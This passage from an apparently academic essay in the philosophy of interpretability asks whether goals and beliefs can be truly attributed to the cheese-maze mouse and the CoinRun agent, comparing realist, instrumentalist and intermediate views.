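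In the cheese maze, the claim that the mouse seeks cheese in some situations does well on all three conditions. The mouse often went to places that only an edited activation indicated, including in mazes that the researchers had not used to choose the edit, and a rule such as "move towards yellow" cannot explain how it got round the walls. The obvious rival explanation is that the mouse wants to reach the corner and takes cheese as a sign of where the corner is. The mouse would then have to be wrong about the corner in one maze and right about it in the next, although it sees the whole maze each time. The trainers rewarded cheese, so seeking it is not a proxy goal here, but the result shows that a goal attribution can meet the conditions. It leaves open whether "cheese" or "something yellow" better describes what the mouse seeks.

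Whether the mouse has the corner as a second goal is undetermined for a different reason from the CoinRun agent's goal. The mouse's choices might be explained by several goals, by a single utility function, or by a desire for cheese that it expects to find at the top right. The last two accounts may predict different choices from the first, but nobody has yet compared them carefully. All but the strictest instrumentalist can treat this as an open question that more experiments might answer.

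More experiments on the frozen policy will not help decide between the two versions of the CoinRun agent. A realist will say the answer may lie in the network's internal states, and that both attributions are false if these contain no separate belief and goal. On the intermediate view, there is no fact to discover as long as only the frozen policy's behaviour counts. That seems the more reasonable conclusion unless someone finds a separate belief and goal in the network, because nothing known about the agent so far would be different if one description were true and the other false. An instrumentalist would refuse to call any of the verdicts in the table true or false, but would still have to admit that "it seeks to be at the wall" led to a wrong prediction every time the agent reached the permeable wall.
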